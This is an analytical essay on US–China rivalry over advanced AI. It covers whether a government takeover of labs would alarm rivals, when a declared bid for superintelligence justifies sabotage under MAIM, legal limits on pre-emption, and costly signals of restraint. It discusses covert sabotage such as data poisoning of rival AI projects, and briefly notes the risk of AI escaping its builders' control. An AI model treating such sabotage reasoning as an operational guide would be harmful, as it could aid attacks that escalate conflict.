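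*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought, predicts roughly this response from China. China might also try harder to steal American models, or to slow America down by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A single project could attract more serious attacks, and attract them earlier, before its defences were complete.

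Like Aschenbrenner, Forethought thinks that a larger lead, which a merger might provide, could let America slow down later. But Beijing would see the acceleration first and would have to trust that America would slow down later. Forethought adds that a government that merged its laboratories to beat China might find it politically harder to pause.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares an American national project with today's lightly regulated companies. It rates the risk of war as high for the project and medium for the companies. The risk of misuse is low for the project and high for the companies, because fewer people could get hold of a project's dangerous models. The risk of losing control of AI is high in both cases. These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and the high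 risk of war partly reflects their definition of the project as a race for unilateral control over AI worldwide. A takeover meant to slow AI down might be less dangerous.

Military direction or a drop in publications would make the innocent explanations less convincing. A merged laboratory would have no American competitors to hide its work from, so a rival would reasonably conclude that it was publishing less to keep secrets from foreigners. Those might still be secrets that any careful government would keep, such as how to make a biological weapon.

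### Why a takeover could reassure a rival

A government that controlled the laboratories could make promises on their behalf. Beijing has some reason to doubt that Washington can do so now, since Hegseth could not get one company to accept new contract terms. A pledge to stop training more powerful models would be more believable from a government that could order its own staff to stop. But Washington could get much of this authority without a merger. Forethought suggests, for example, that several companies could continue to compete but would need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI.

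Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a government project could be designed to stop safely, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. Technical staff and leaders could both call an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block it from training a new model.

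Warnings would also have to travel quickly. Her model is CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to American leaders. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time this intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also proposes a division to plan for crises with rivals, and a separate project to develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement, perhaps through controls built into AI chips.

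The Chinese government would be unable to observe most of these arrangements. A rival could believe in a pause once it saw the board refuse a training run, but an organisational chart would be little proof. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to plan how America would use a decisive advantage without violence and while preserving its adversaries' sovereignty, though she admits that this may be impossible. The plan would do little to reassure those adversaries, because it assumes that America might gain the advantage they fear.

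Forethought's main objection to a merger is that it would concentrate too much power at home, which also matters to people abroad. Competition limits a private laboratory whatever its intentions, while the checks on a single project would be government policy, which a later government could reverse. Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring those checks. Foreigners would have even more reason to ask, since they could not vote or sue. Forethought guesses that a merger would be bad overall, but finds this very unclear. It accepts that it could be wrong about the race, for example if China lacked the chips to respond.

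Better security also has mixed effects, as Katzke and Futerman warned. Barnett and Scher add that a standoff based on sabotage requires security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for governments to watch and disrupt each other's projects. A takeover might make American laboratories too secure for other governments to do this.

A government takeover of AI laboratories would probably alarm rival states before it reassured them. Within months, rivals would see that the government was pooling chips and researchers, but they would have no proof that it was willing to stop development until it actually did.

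### How much ownership would change

Many people in Washington already treat Chinese AI companies as instruments of the state. The Pentagon designates some firms as "Chinese Military Companies". Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, including some with that designation. The Congressional Research Service found that Chinese state funds often take stakes or board seats, but Daily Maverick's columnist goes too far in asserting that the Party is expected to hold shares in China's equivalents of the American AI giants.

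An official in Beijing could make the same case about American companies using only public statements. Anthropic's models run on classified networks, and its chief executive says he believes in using AI "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". When the company refused a request from the defence secretary, he threatened to compel it. According to Mint, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, allegedly under heavy pressure from the White House, less than two weeks after dismissing him.

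It is harder to show that Beijing sees American AI laboratories as arms of the state. No official Chinese statement seems to have described them that way. Zhang's article on the Genesis Mission argued almost the reverse, that Washington had become a tenant of its technology companies. Foreigners can also verify that American companies have acted independently of the government. Anthropic, for example, publicly refused the Pentagon, took it to court and won one of its two cases.

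An official who took this independence seriously would see a government takeover as a real change, but one who already regarded the companies as state instruments would learn much less from it. A promise never to nationalise them would reassure him just as little. He would care more about whether the American military could get the most capable AI when it wanted it. The Anthropic dispute suggests that it could. A private company's power to refuse protects a rival state only if the government has no other supplier, and according to Rozenshtein, other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

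## Whether a declaration should trigger a response

No rival in the preceding cases attacked a programme because of a declaration. This offers limited reassurance, because no government in those cases openly said it wanted AI powerful enough to leave every other country defenceless. The table compares what each government or official body announced with the money and authority it had.

| Case | Declaration | Resources and authority | Rival's response |
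|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | None; the project was secret | About 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year; full wartime powers | Spying and one modest laboratory, then a crash programme after Hiroshima |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 | A defence to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" | More than $60 billion by 2000; no working system | Protests, arms talks, relabelled research and plans for cheap countermeasures |
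| Made in China 2025, 2015 | Market-share targets; world leadership in manufacturing by 2049 | State funds and orders to local governments | Tariffs on a list of goods chosen partly from the plan |
| China's AI plan, 2017 | The world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 | State support for companies that were already investing | Chip controls in 2022, which an official defended partly by citing the plan |
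| Call for an AGI Manhattan Project, 2024 | A race to acquire AGI | None; the commission only advises Congress | Criticism in state media |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | An effort comparable to the Manhattan Project | Over $5 billion in agency pledges; no 2027 money from Congress by late November | No official comment at the launch; specialists disagreed |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Continued American leadership in "Super Intelligence" | A task force with no known budget or power over companies | Polite words about the new name; no known comment on the Force |
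| Pressure on AI laboratories, 2026 | Threats of compulsion and talk of public shareholdings | Strong legal powers that the government had not used against a laboratory | None known |

A programme's size had little to do with how boldly anyone announced it. The Manhattan Project was the largest effort relative to the economy and had no declaration, while the commission that called for a race to AGI could not fund one. Rivals also made their most expensive responses to things they could see for themselves. Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima, and the legal case for Washington's tariffs rested on Chinese conduct.

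The cases differ in how much the wording mattered. American officials used the text of Made in China 2025 to decide which products to tax. Soviet ministries used Reagan's speech to get money for projects they already had. A declaration can therefore strengthen the people in a rival government who want to respond, even if its leaders are doubtful. Chinese officials said little about American AI slogans but complained loudly about American bans and sanctions.

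These cases were chosen because they are prominent, so they can't show how often a declared bid is real or how often a rival attacks. They leave out secret programmes that nobody discovered, plans that nobody abroad noticed, and programmes that rivals did attack, such as Nazi Germany's and Iran's nuclear research. Three of the eight rows also come from a single American administration.

### Acting on a declared bid

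The main argument for treating a declared bid for a strategic monopoly as grounds for action is that conclusive proof might come only once the monopoly exists, when the victim could do nothing about it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the rival's position as a game, adapted from Fearon's work on signals. A leading state knows whether it would violate its rival's sovereignty once it had a decisive advantage, but the rival does not. The leading state sends a message, and the rival then either starts a preventive conflict, which ends the game, or lets the game continue and risks having its sovereignty violated.

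A state that openly announces a bid for monopoly tells its rival something that spies and satellites might never have established. Such an announcement would also be much better evidence than ordinary talk of dominance, because politicians can win votes by promising to lead the world and have little need to promise to disarm it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state making a bid would admit it openly with probability 0.2 and any other state would make the same claim with probability 0.01. Bayes' rule would then raise a rival's estimate that the state is making a bid from 10% to 69%, whereas talk of dominance raised it only to 14%.

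Hendrycks and Khoja also argue on moral grounds that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They accept that few people see it this way yet, but expect norms to change as officials understand the stakes. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Historically, states have resorted to preventive war when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage in power, as Rendall and colleagues note.

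The argument about timing depends on how accurately the rival can estimate the time left. Reagan announced SDI decades before anyone expected it to work. If a government declared a bid for superintelligence ten years before it could succeed, its rival could wait for better evidence and still act in time.

### Asking before acting

A more cautious rival would treat the declaration as a reason to monitor the project more closely, demand an explanation or ask for an inspection. Governments already do some of this. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that the United States probably began closely monitoring Chinese AI in 2015, when Beijing published Made in China 2025.

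*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, shows how a formal procedure might work. A worried government would notify the other side, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the worried government could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the order, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search anyone who left.

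Under this procedure, either the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of itself, because the treaty's executive council must approve every such inspection by consensus and would at first consist of only those two countries. The other side could infer only a little from a refusal, because a government might refuse an inspection to protect its companies' trade secrets.

A rival without a treaty can still ask the declaring state for an explanation. It loses little if that state turns out to be harmless, and it can escalate later if the answer is evasive.

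### Judging by what a state builds

Gorbachev told Reagan that states judge a weapon by its capabilities, whatever its owner says in public. This view implies that a rival should ignore declarations. A rival that waited for a public announcement would have missed the Manhattan Project, and an analyst who took American slogans of 2025 and 2026 literally would have mistaken a science programme and a task force for superintelligence projects.

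Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this kind of evidence in *Against racing to AGI* to argue that no AGI race was under way when they wrote. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies were publishing many of their best models. They thought all three would be quite unlikely in a real race. The White House published a plan called *Winning the Race* that same year.

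If a rival ignored declarations, politicians abroad would have no reason to tailor them to influence it. But the rival would also lose scarce evidence. AI hardware has many uses, so a rival that sees a large new data centre may have only the builder's statements to suggest its purpose. Those statements deserve little weight if they are campaign slogans and more if they are detailed instructions to a funded agency.

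### A threshold for acting

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the probability that a state is making a bid for a strategic monopoly. Acting against it costs C whether or not the bid is real. If it is real, the action stops it with probability s and prevents a loss L. On average, acting therefore saves p × s × L, and it pays only if that is more than C:

p > C / (sL)

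With invented values of C = 20, s = 0.5 and L = 100, the threshold is 20/50, or 40%. In the earlier example, the probability after talk of dominance was 14%, which is below the threshold. It was 57% after the transfer of chips to a closed military site and 69% after an open declaration of a bid, both above the threshold. Whether a declaration should trigger action therefore depends heavily on what the state declared.

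The threshold also depends on the action. A formal protest might have a downside of only 0.5 and a 5% chance of stopping a bid. The threshold would then be 0.5/5, or 10%, so a 14% probability would justify a protest even though it could not justify sabotage.

The formula leaves out retaliation for a failed attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes it in a model of nuclear first strikes, where an attacker who fails to destroy the other side's weapons suffers a loss D. Adding the same term here raises the threshold to (C + (1 − s)D) / (sL). If D is 40, the threshold doubles to 80%, which even an open declaration does not meet.

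*Strategic Preemption* argues that the fear of retaliation, which restrains nuclear powers, disappears in a race to AGI because the winner would dominate the loser completely. That may be true once the race is over, but a state whose unfinished project comes under attack still has its nuclear weapons. Its rival therefore has to consider the risk of nuclear retaliation for as long as sabotage is possible.

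The same numbers can be used to compare immediate sabotage with inspecting first and sabotaging only if the bid is real. The comparison again ignores retaliation, and it assumes that a reliable inspection adds 1 to the rival's loss. If the chance that the bid is real is 14%, the rival's expected loss is 14 from doing nothing, 27 from immediate sabotage and about 11 from inspecting first. At 57%, the expected losses are 57, 49 and 41. Inspecting first is best in both cases if the delay does no harm.

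The result could change if the delay gave the other state time to protect its project. At 57%, immediate sabotage is the better choice if waiting would cut the chance of success from 50% to below about 37%. This supports the fear that proof may come too late, but only for a rival that already has strong evidence. At 14%, immediate sabotage is worse than doing nothing, however urgent the matter seems.

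### How large the loss would be

L is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The threshold falls to 20% if L is 200 and to about 13% if L is 300, when mere talk of dominance would justify sabotage. If L is 50, the threshold rises to 80%, and nothing in the examples would justify sabotage. Two officials who agree on all the evidence about a rival's intentions could therefore still disagree about whether to attack, because they estimate L differently.

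The literature offers little help in judging what a state would gain from superintelligence. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the gains "notably amorphous". They could range from permanently dominating everyone else to avoiding domination, or destruction by someone else's reckless project. *Strategic Preemption* simply assumes total domination. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

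Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state get what it wants from any adversary, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with almost no harm to itself. A state with only a decisive advantage might find a confrontation too damaging, so its rival's expected loss would be smaller.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would gain even a decisive advantage, because it would have to keep control of its AI, which would be harder if AI systems improved themselves very quickly. This gives a rival good reason to worry less about conquest, but not to lower L by much, since an AI that escaped its builders could harm the rival as well.

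L should also allow for bids that fail on their own. If only one unopposed bid in four would produce superintelligence, an L of 100 becomes an average loss of 25, and the threshold rises to 160%. Sabotage would then not be worthwhile even if the state were certainly making a bid.

An attack on a nuclear power could end in catastrophe, which would make C enormous. Some people may argue that losing to a superintelligence would be so terrible that any probability of it justifies action, but a rival that counts only one of the two catastrophes will always reach the conclusion it started with.

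### False alarms and missed warnings

Each rule for when to act would produce different mistakes. In a hypothetical group of 200 states, 20 are making a bid, and the probabilities are the same as before. Acting incurs a loss of 20 each time and stops half of the real bids it targets.

| Act on | Real bids | False alarms | Missed bids | Cost of acting | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of dominance | 12 | 72 | 8 | 1,680 | 600 |
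| Chips moved to a closed military site | 12 | 9 | 8 | 420 | 600 |
| An open declaration of a bid | 4 | about 2 | 16 | about 116 | 200 |

Responding to talk does almost three times as much harm as it prevents. An open declaration would be strong evidence of a bid, and responding to one prevents more harm than it causes, with few false alarms. But states rarely make such declarations, so a rival that relied on them alone would miss four bids in five.

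Watching what a state builds is also less reliable than the table suggests, because observers may misunderstand what they see. Arnold imagines American analysts noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips. They conclude that China is surging ahead and trigger plans for sabotage, but the chips are for a nationwide cloud computing service. In his opposite example, American spies miss a powerful new design for AI models, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone responds.

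Arnold thinks the usual measures of progress, computing power, chips and data centres, are poor ones on their own because better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models and surprised senior American officials. A rival also has to watch many places, since at least a dozen American laboratories were developing advanced models when he wrote.

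Uncertainty could lead to an attack. A government that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better information or strike immediately, and it knows its rival faces the same choice. Each may then consider striking first because it expects the other to strike. Arnold still regards MAIM as a useful starting point, but wants governments to track more kinds of evidence and agree on clear thresholds for action.

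Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. MAIM did not create these problems, but governments can still make them worse by choosing a bad trigger. In the example, a trigger that relied on talk of dominance would add 72 false alarms and find no bids that the chip transfers could not also have revealed.

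### If rivals punish words

A state that expects to be attacked for declaring its aims will probably stop declaring them. Beijing dropped the name "Made in China 2025" under the much milder pressure of tariffs but kept the projects. Delaney observes that if Washington expected sabotage and thought it would have to back down, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not visibly.

The states with the most to hide would probably stop making declarations first, and declarations would lose their value as evidence. If states making a bid for superintelligence became no more likely than others to declare one, a declaration would leave a rival's estimate of the probability of a bid at 10% instead of raising it to 69%. The rival would still be ready to attack in response to a declaration.

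Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, perhaps with help from AI, rather than just stay silent. This would also make rivals' other evidence less reliable. A government that hid its programme from foreigners might also have to hide it from its own legislators and outside scientists, who then couldn't object if it was unsafe.

The draft agreement tries to limit concealment by banning attempts to defeat monitoring by other countries' satellites and similar means. It also protects whistleblowers and offers asylum to them and their families. An engineer who knew about a secret project could be much more useful to a rival than a public speech, but would take a personal risk by coming forward.

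Responding more mildly to declarations would preserve more of their value as signals, because politicians have less reason to hide what their government is doing if an alarming speech usually leads to a request for an explanation.

### Whose words count

A government that wanted to treat declarations as triggers would first have to decide whose declarations count. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026. He has more authority over American policy than anyone else, but his post gave no orders. The 2024 commission used more precise language but had no authority to act on it.

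A declaration is harder to interpret when it comes from a company executive. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker for simplicity, but acknowledges that many independent companies make key decisions about American AI. He thinks the government would get more involved if China began to attack. Before any attack, a chief executive's promise to build superintelligence might describe the country's most advanced project without describing the government's intentions.

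The legal form of a statement is some guide to how seriously a rival should take it. A rival can learn more from a law that funds a programme than from an executive order that depends on future funding, and more from the order than from an online post. But this ranking fails for secret programmes. Congress funded the Manhattan Project when hardly any of its members knew what the money was for.

Translation adds another risk of error, especially now that American agencies call ordinary AI "Super Intelligence". If a phrase were the trigger for a response, an analyst would first have to check who used it, what it meant at the time and whether the speaker could do what it described. A government that made these checks would in effect be following the more cautious policy of asking questions first.

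### Anticipatory self-defence

International law gives little support to an attack based on declared intent. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, explain the rules in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, which summarises their 2024 book chapter on sabotaging Chinese AI. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Corn and Jensen list three exceptions: the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises force, or a state defends itself under Article 51 against an armed attack that is under way or imminent. Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate.

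Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States. They reached this view knowing that China had publicly announced its aim to be the leading AI power by 2030. A declared bid to disarm every rival would be far more threatening, and it would be evidence of hostile intent. But if the necessary AI was still years away, a government would struggle to show that an attack was imminent.

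The other two exceptions would rarely help. Neither the United States nor China is likely to consent to an attack on its own data centres, and either could veto Security Council authorisation for one.

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity*, the lawyers Grimal and Pollard argue that AI systems with physical bodies could lawfully authorise pre-emptive force against grave threats that are not yet imminent. They call their stance "highly provocative", which suggests it is far from the ordinary view.

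The draft treaty says that self-defence against superintelligence may require pre-emptive action, and it would permit members to act on credible evidence that a state "imminently intends" to carry out prohibited work. A declaration could be part of that evidence. The permitted actions include cyberattacks and military strikes, but only as a last resort. Except in emergencies, a government would first have to try measures such as sanctions. A government that attacked would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop.

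Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, so between members the treaty might work as advance consent. Its text also permits attacks on countries that never joined, but those countries would not have consented, so an attacker would still have to meet the ordinary test under Article 51.

Covert cyber operations have a better legal case. Corn and Jensen think that data poisoning (corrupting the data an AI system learns from) would probably not amount to force. It could still break the rule against intervention if it coerced another country over a matter that country is entitled to decide for itself. They find little state practice to settle where coercion begins, and judge that carefully designed operations might stay within the law.

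Sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is hard to classify as either disruption or coercion. A saboteur who quietly spoils some data may only be slowing a project down, but a government that uses sabotage to make its rival abandon superintelligence is trying to dictate the rival's choice. Deterrence usually requires the government to state that purpose openly, and the more openly it does so, the more its action looks like coercion.

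A frightened government might still break the law. But if it attacked unlawfully, it would probably lose allies, and a serious enough attack would give the victim its own right of self-defence. Both consequences should be included in C.

### Where to draw a red line

A red line is a threshold that a state warns its rival not to cross. Critics of MAIM complain that it has no red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence recursion, meaning fully automated AI research, is one. By this standard, a speech announcing a recursion would not be enough to trigger sabotage.

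They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. The United States has threatened a nuclear response to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without specifying how destructive an attack would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threat. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably". A government could begin with a vague warning and clarify it through regular talks or, if those failed, through its first mild acts of sabotage.

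Delaney offers a similar example. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it knew there would be no response. He also notes that a determined state could exploit the vagueness by enlarging its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because recursive self-improvement by an AI might look from outside like any other heavy use of a data centre. If a cyberattack shut down the grid, everyone would notice, even if they disagreed about how to respond. Uncertainty about how a state would respond can deter its rivals, but uncertainty about whether the act has taken place is much more likely to cause a mistaken attack.

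AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether such red lines would be useful, and even supporters saw practical difficulties. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". One difficulty is that self-improvement is hard to define, since even software that makes other programs run faster can contribute to it. One participant warned that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. Another feared that lines drawn too early could hold back beneficial work.

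The draft agreement relies on a crude measure, the amount of computation used in training. It bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, far fewer than companies already use for their leading models, and requires monitoring above 10^22. Its technical body can change these numbers as methods improve, which would matter if another company repeated DeepSeek's success with less computing power. Under the agreement, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim" of building superintelligence.

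Under that presumption, governments would not need to interpret speeches. A member that trained a forbidden model could not excuse it by promising to use the model for medicine, and a president who boasted about winning would break no rule if the country's laboratories stayed below the limit. The presumption would also apply to some harmless projects, although the technical body could approve exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Governments would have to agree on the limits before a crisis, while each could still expect the others to be bound by them.

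## How a state could signal moderation

A government that asks a rival to explain an alarming AI project will probably hear that the project threatens nobody. The rival can say this whether or not it is true, and Gorbachev gave little weight to Reagan's similar assurance about SDI, even when Reagan offered to share it. A more convincing signal may matter a great deal, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war over AGI is particularly plausible if a state will not or cannot commit in advance not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries.

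### Why sacrifice alone is not enough

The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out the main theory of reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, trustworthy states prefer to cooperate as long as the other side does too, while untrustworthy ones would rather exploit a cooperative partner. Before anything larger is at stake, a trustworthy state can show that it is trustworthy by making a concession that leaves it somewhat exposed. The concession has to be large enough that an untrustworthy state wouldn't make it just to cheat later, but small enough that a trustworthy state would take the risk.

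Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks, so the announcement did more to persuade Western leaders of Soviet moderation than decades of peace slogans had.

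Bayes' rule shows the difference, again with invented numbers. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a state is bidding for a strategic monopoly. The probability that a state would promise not to seek dominance is 0.9 if it has no such aim and 0.8 if it is making a bid. The promise lowers the rival's estimate only to 37%. Now suppose the probability that a state would admit inspectors is 0.6 if it has no such aim and 0.1 if it is making a bid. If the state admits them, the rival's estimate falls from 40% to 10%. If the state refuses, the estimate rises to 60%, even though many harmless states would also refuse.

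A large sacrifice doesn't necessarily show that a state is moderate. Suppose that winning the rival's trust is worth 10 to a moderate state and 30 to a state making a bid for superintelligence, because a relaxed rival would give the bidding state time to finish. Both states would accept a loss of 5 to win that trust, but only the bidding state would accept a loss of 15. The rival needs a gesture that only a moderate state would make. A moderate state might lose 5 by making such a gesture, while a bidding state would lose 50 because the gesture stops the work its bid depends on.

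*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET study of costly signals in AI by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (then a member of OpenAI's board), adds that a sender's other conduct can drown out a signal. OpenAI published a frank account of the dangers of its GPT-4 model in March 2023, but the success of ChatGPT, released four months earlier, had already pushed its competitors to hurry. Anthropic had meanwhile held back its own chatbot, Claude, to avoid adding to the rush. The study treats that delay as a costly signal, since Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. A government could easily have OpenAI's problem if it published careful safety rules while its leader promised to win the race.

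### Kennedy's overture of June 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy gave a graduation speech at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and rejected a "Pax Americana enforced on the world by American weapons of war". He announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a ban on nuclear tests, and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

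Kennedy gave up little when he pledged not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November, and its scientists still had plenty of data to analyse. But breaking the pledge would have been public and embarrassing, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not have to trust anyone's word that Kennedy was keeping it, because an atmospheric explosion scatters radioactive debris that other countries can detect.

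The Soviet Union responded quickly. Newspapers printed the speech in full, and the government soon stopped jamming most Voice of America broadcasts. Khrushchev told an American envoy that it was the best speech by a president since Roosevelt. Khrushchev also announced a halt to the production of strategic bombers, according to *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), an essay by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. At the United Nations, Moscow dropped its objection to sending observers to Yemen, and Washington stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation.

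On 20 June the two governments signed an agreement to set up the hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow for use in a crisis. The agreement specified the equipment and a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The link was working by 30 August.

In July Khrushchev proposed banning tests everywhere except underground, and on 5 August the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on those terms. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspection. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb. Khrushchev had offered at most two or three and suspected the inspectors would be spies.

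### What the speech can take credit for

Etzioni saw these months as a partial test of the idea that small, announced, unilateral steps can lead a rival to respond in kind. The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed such a strategy the year before. The timing fits Etzioni's reading, and several of the Soviet replies would be hard to explain if Khrushchev had taken the speech for propaganda.

Much of what followed was already under way, though. The governments had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958 and were also negotiating the hotline, and Khrushchev had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy announced them. The missile crisis had frightened both leaders. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, which gave him another reason to improve relations with Washington, and the Soviet Union was relying more on missiles than on bombers anyway. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed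 Peace* (1999) treats the treaty as part of a wider settlement in Europe, in which it mattered a great deal to Moscow that West Germany have no nuclear weapons.

The speech most plausibly made it easier for two leaders who already wanted an agreement to reach one. That is a real achievement, but it is only modest evidence that a speech could win over a rival who doesn't want an agreement. The treaty also did little to slow the arms race. Both countries moved their tests underground and continued them for more than 25 years.

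### Measures open to AI powers

The table applies the same test to six things that a government with an advanced AI project could do.

| Measure | Cost to the state | What a rival could check | How a state could fake or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping monopoly as a stated aim | Some support at home | Only the wording | Keep the project and change the slogan |
| Publishing a project's limits | Freedom to change plans; embarrassment if it breaks them | Budgets, contracts and known sites | Leave out the most sensitive work |
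| Outside inspection | Risk to trade and military secrets | Chips, power use and records at declared sites | Move work elsewhere or expel the inspectors |
| Shared safety research | Little, unless it reveals how models work | Results and the people taking part | Share only harmless findings |
| Joint projects | Money, staff and some control | The joint project itself | Run a better project alone |
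| Verifiable limits on the most alarming work | Possibly the lead itself | Large-scale computing, if both sides monitor it | Hide chips, find more efficient methods or restart |

Dropping monopoly as a stated aim would be the weakest evidence of moderation. When Beijing began to talk less about Made in China 2025, Washington had good reason to discount the change. But the step is so easy that a government with no wish for a monopoly would be foolish not to take it, and it would deprive hawks in the rival's ministries of a quotation they could use to ask for money.

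A published limit is more useful if other states can detect a breach. They could check Kennedy's 1963 pledge not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere by sampling the air, but they have no comparable way to detect AI systems running their own research. A government could instead publish the maximum number of chips it will put in one cluster, the share reserved for outside customers and the people who must approve each large training run. It could make these limits conditional on similar limits abroad, as Kennedy did. A rival could check the cluster's size against satellite photographs and chip purchases, though it would have to take the approvals largely on trust.

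The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent for inspection. For 13 years, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored one in Utah. They checked what came out without needing to see the designs inside. Inspectors of AI projects could similarly count chips and measure electricity use without reading a company's code. But they couldn't track a trained model by watching the gates, because it can leave over a cable. They would also learn the layout of a data centre, which would help anyone planning to sabotage it.

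Joint safety research is weak evidence of a state's intentions, because a state that wanted a monopoly would also want AI that obeyed it. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States pursue safety both alone and with others, and there are reasons to do so even if it doesn't reassure Beijing. Some of this research could also make other promises easier to check. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to test how well their instruments could verify a treaty. American and Chinese researchers could similarly test tools for detecting large training runs, which would reveal less than joint research on how to build better models.

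Joint projects are easy to overrate as signals of moderation. American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in 1975, but relations between the two governments had collapsed by the end of the decade. A joint AI laboratory would be strong evidence of moderation only if each country contributed chips and researchers it would otherwise have used on its own. Each country would then also learn whatever the other did better, so the leading one would probably refuse.

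A limit on fully automated AI research would set back a state making a bid far more than a state without that aim. That makes it the most informative measure, and probably the hardest to agree on. A rival cannot see such research from outside, so the limit would have to apply to something visible, such as how many advanced chips may work together. The missile treaty required both sides to destroy their missiles, but a government would keep its chips under this limit and could restart them in a day. One compromise would be to switch off part of a cluster under seals that both countries monitor. This wouldn't prevent a later bid, but a broken seal would warn the rival and possibly give it weeks to respond.

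### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China had a dialogue on AI, but it lapsed. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the two governments never scheduled a second round after Trump returned to office.

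Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry said he and Xi had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a protocol for keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. He said America could have this conversation because "we are in the lead", and that keeping the lead was of the utmost importance. Fudan University observes that this focus on non-state actors shifted attention from what the two states might do to each other to a threat they shared. That made agreement easier but did not address Beijing's main worry about American superintelligence.

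Chinese and US officials discussed AI again in September alongside trade (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

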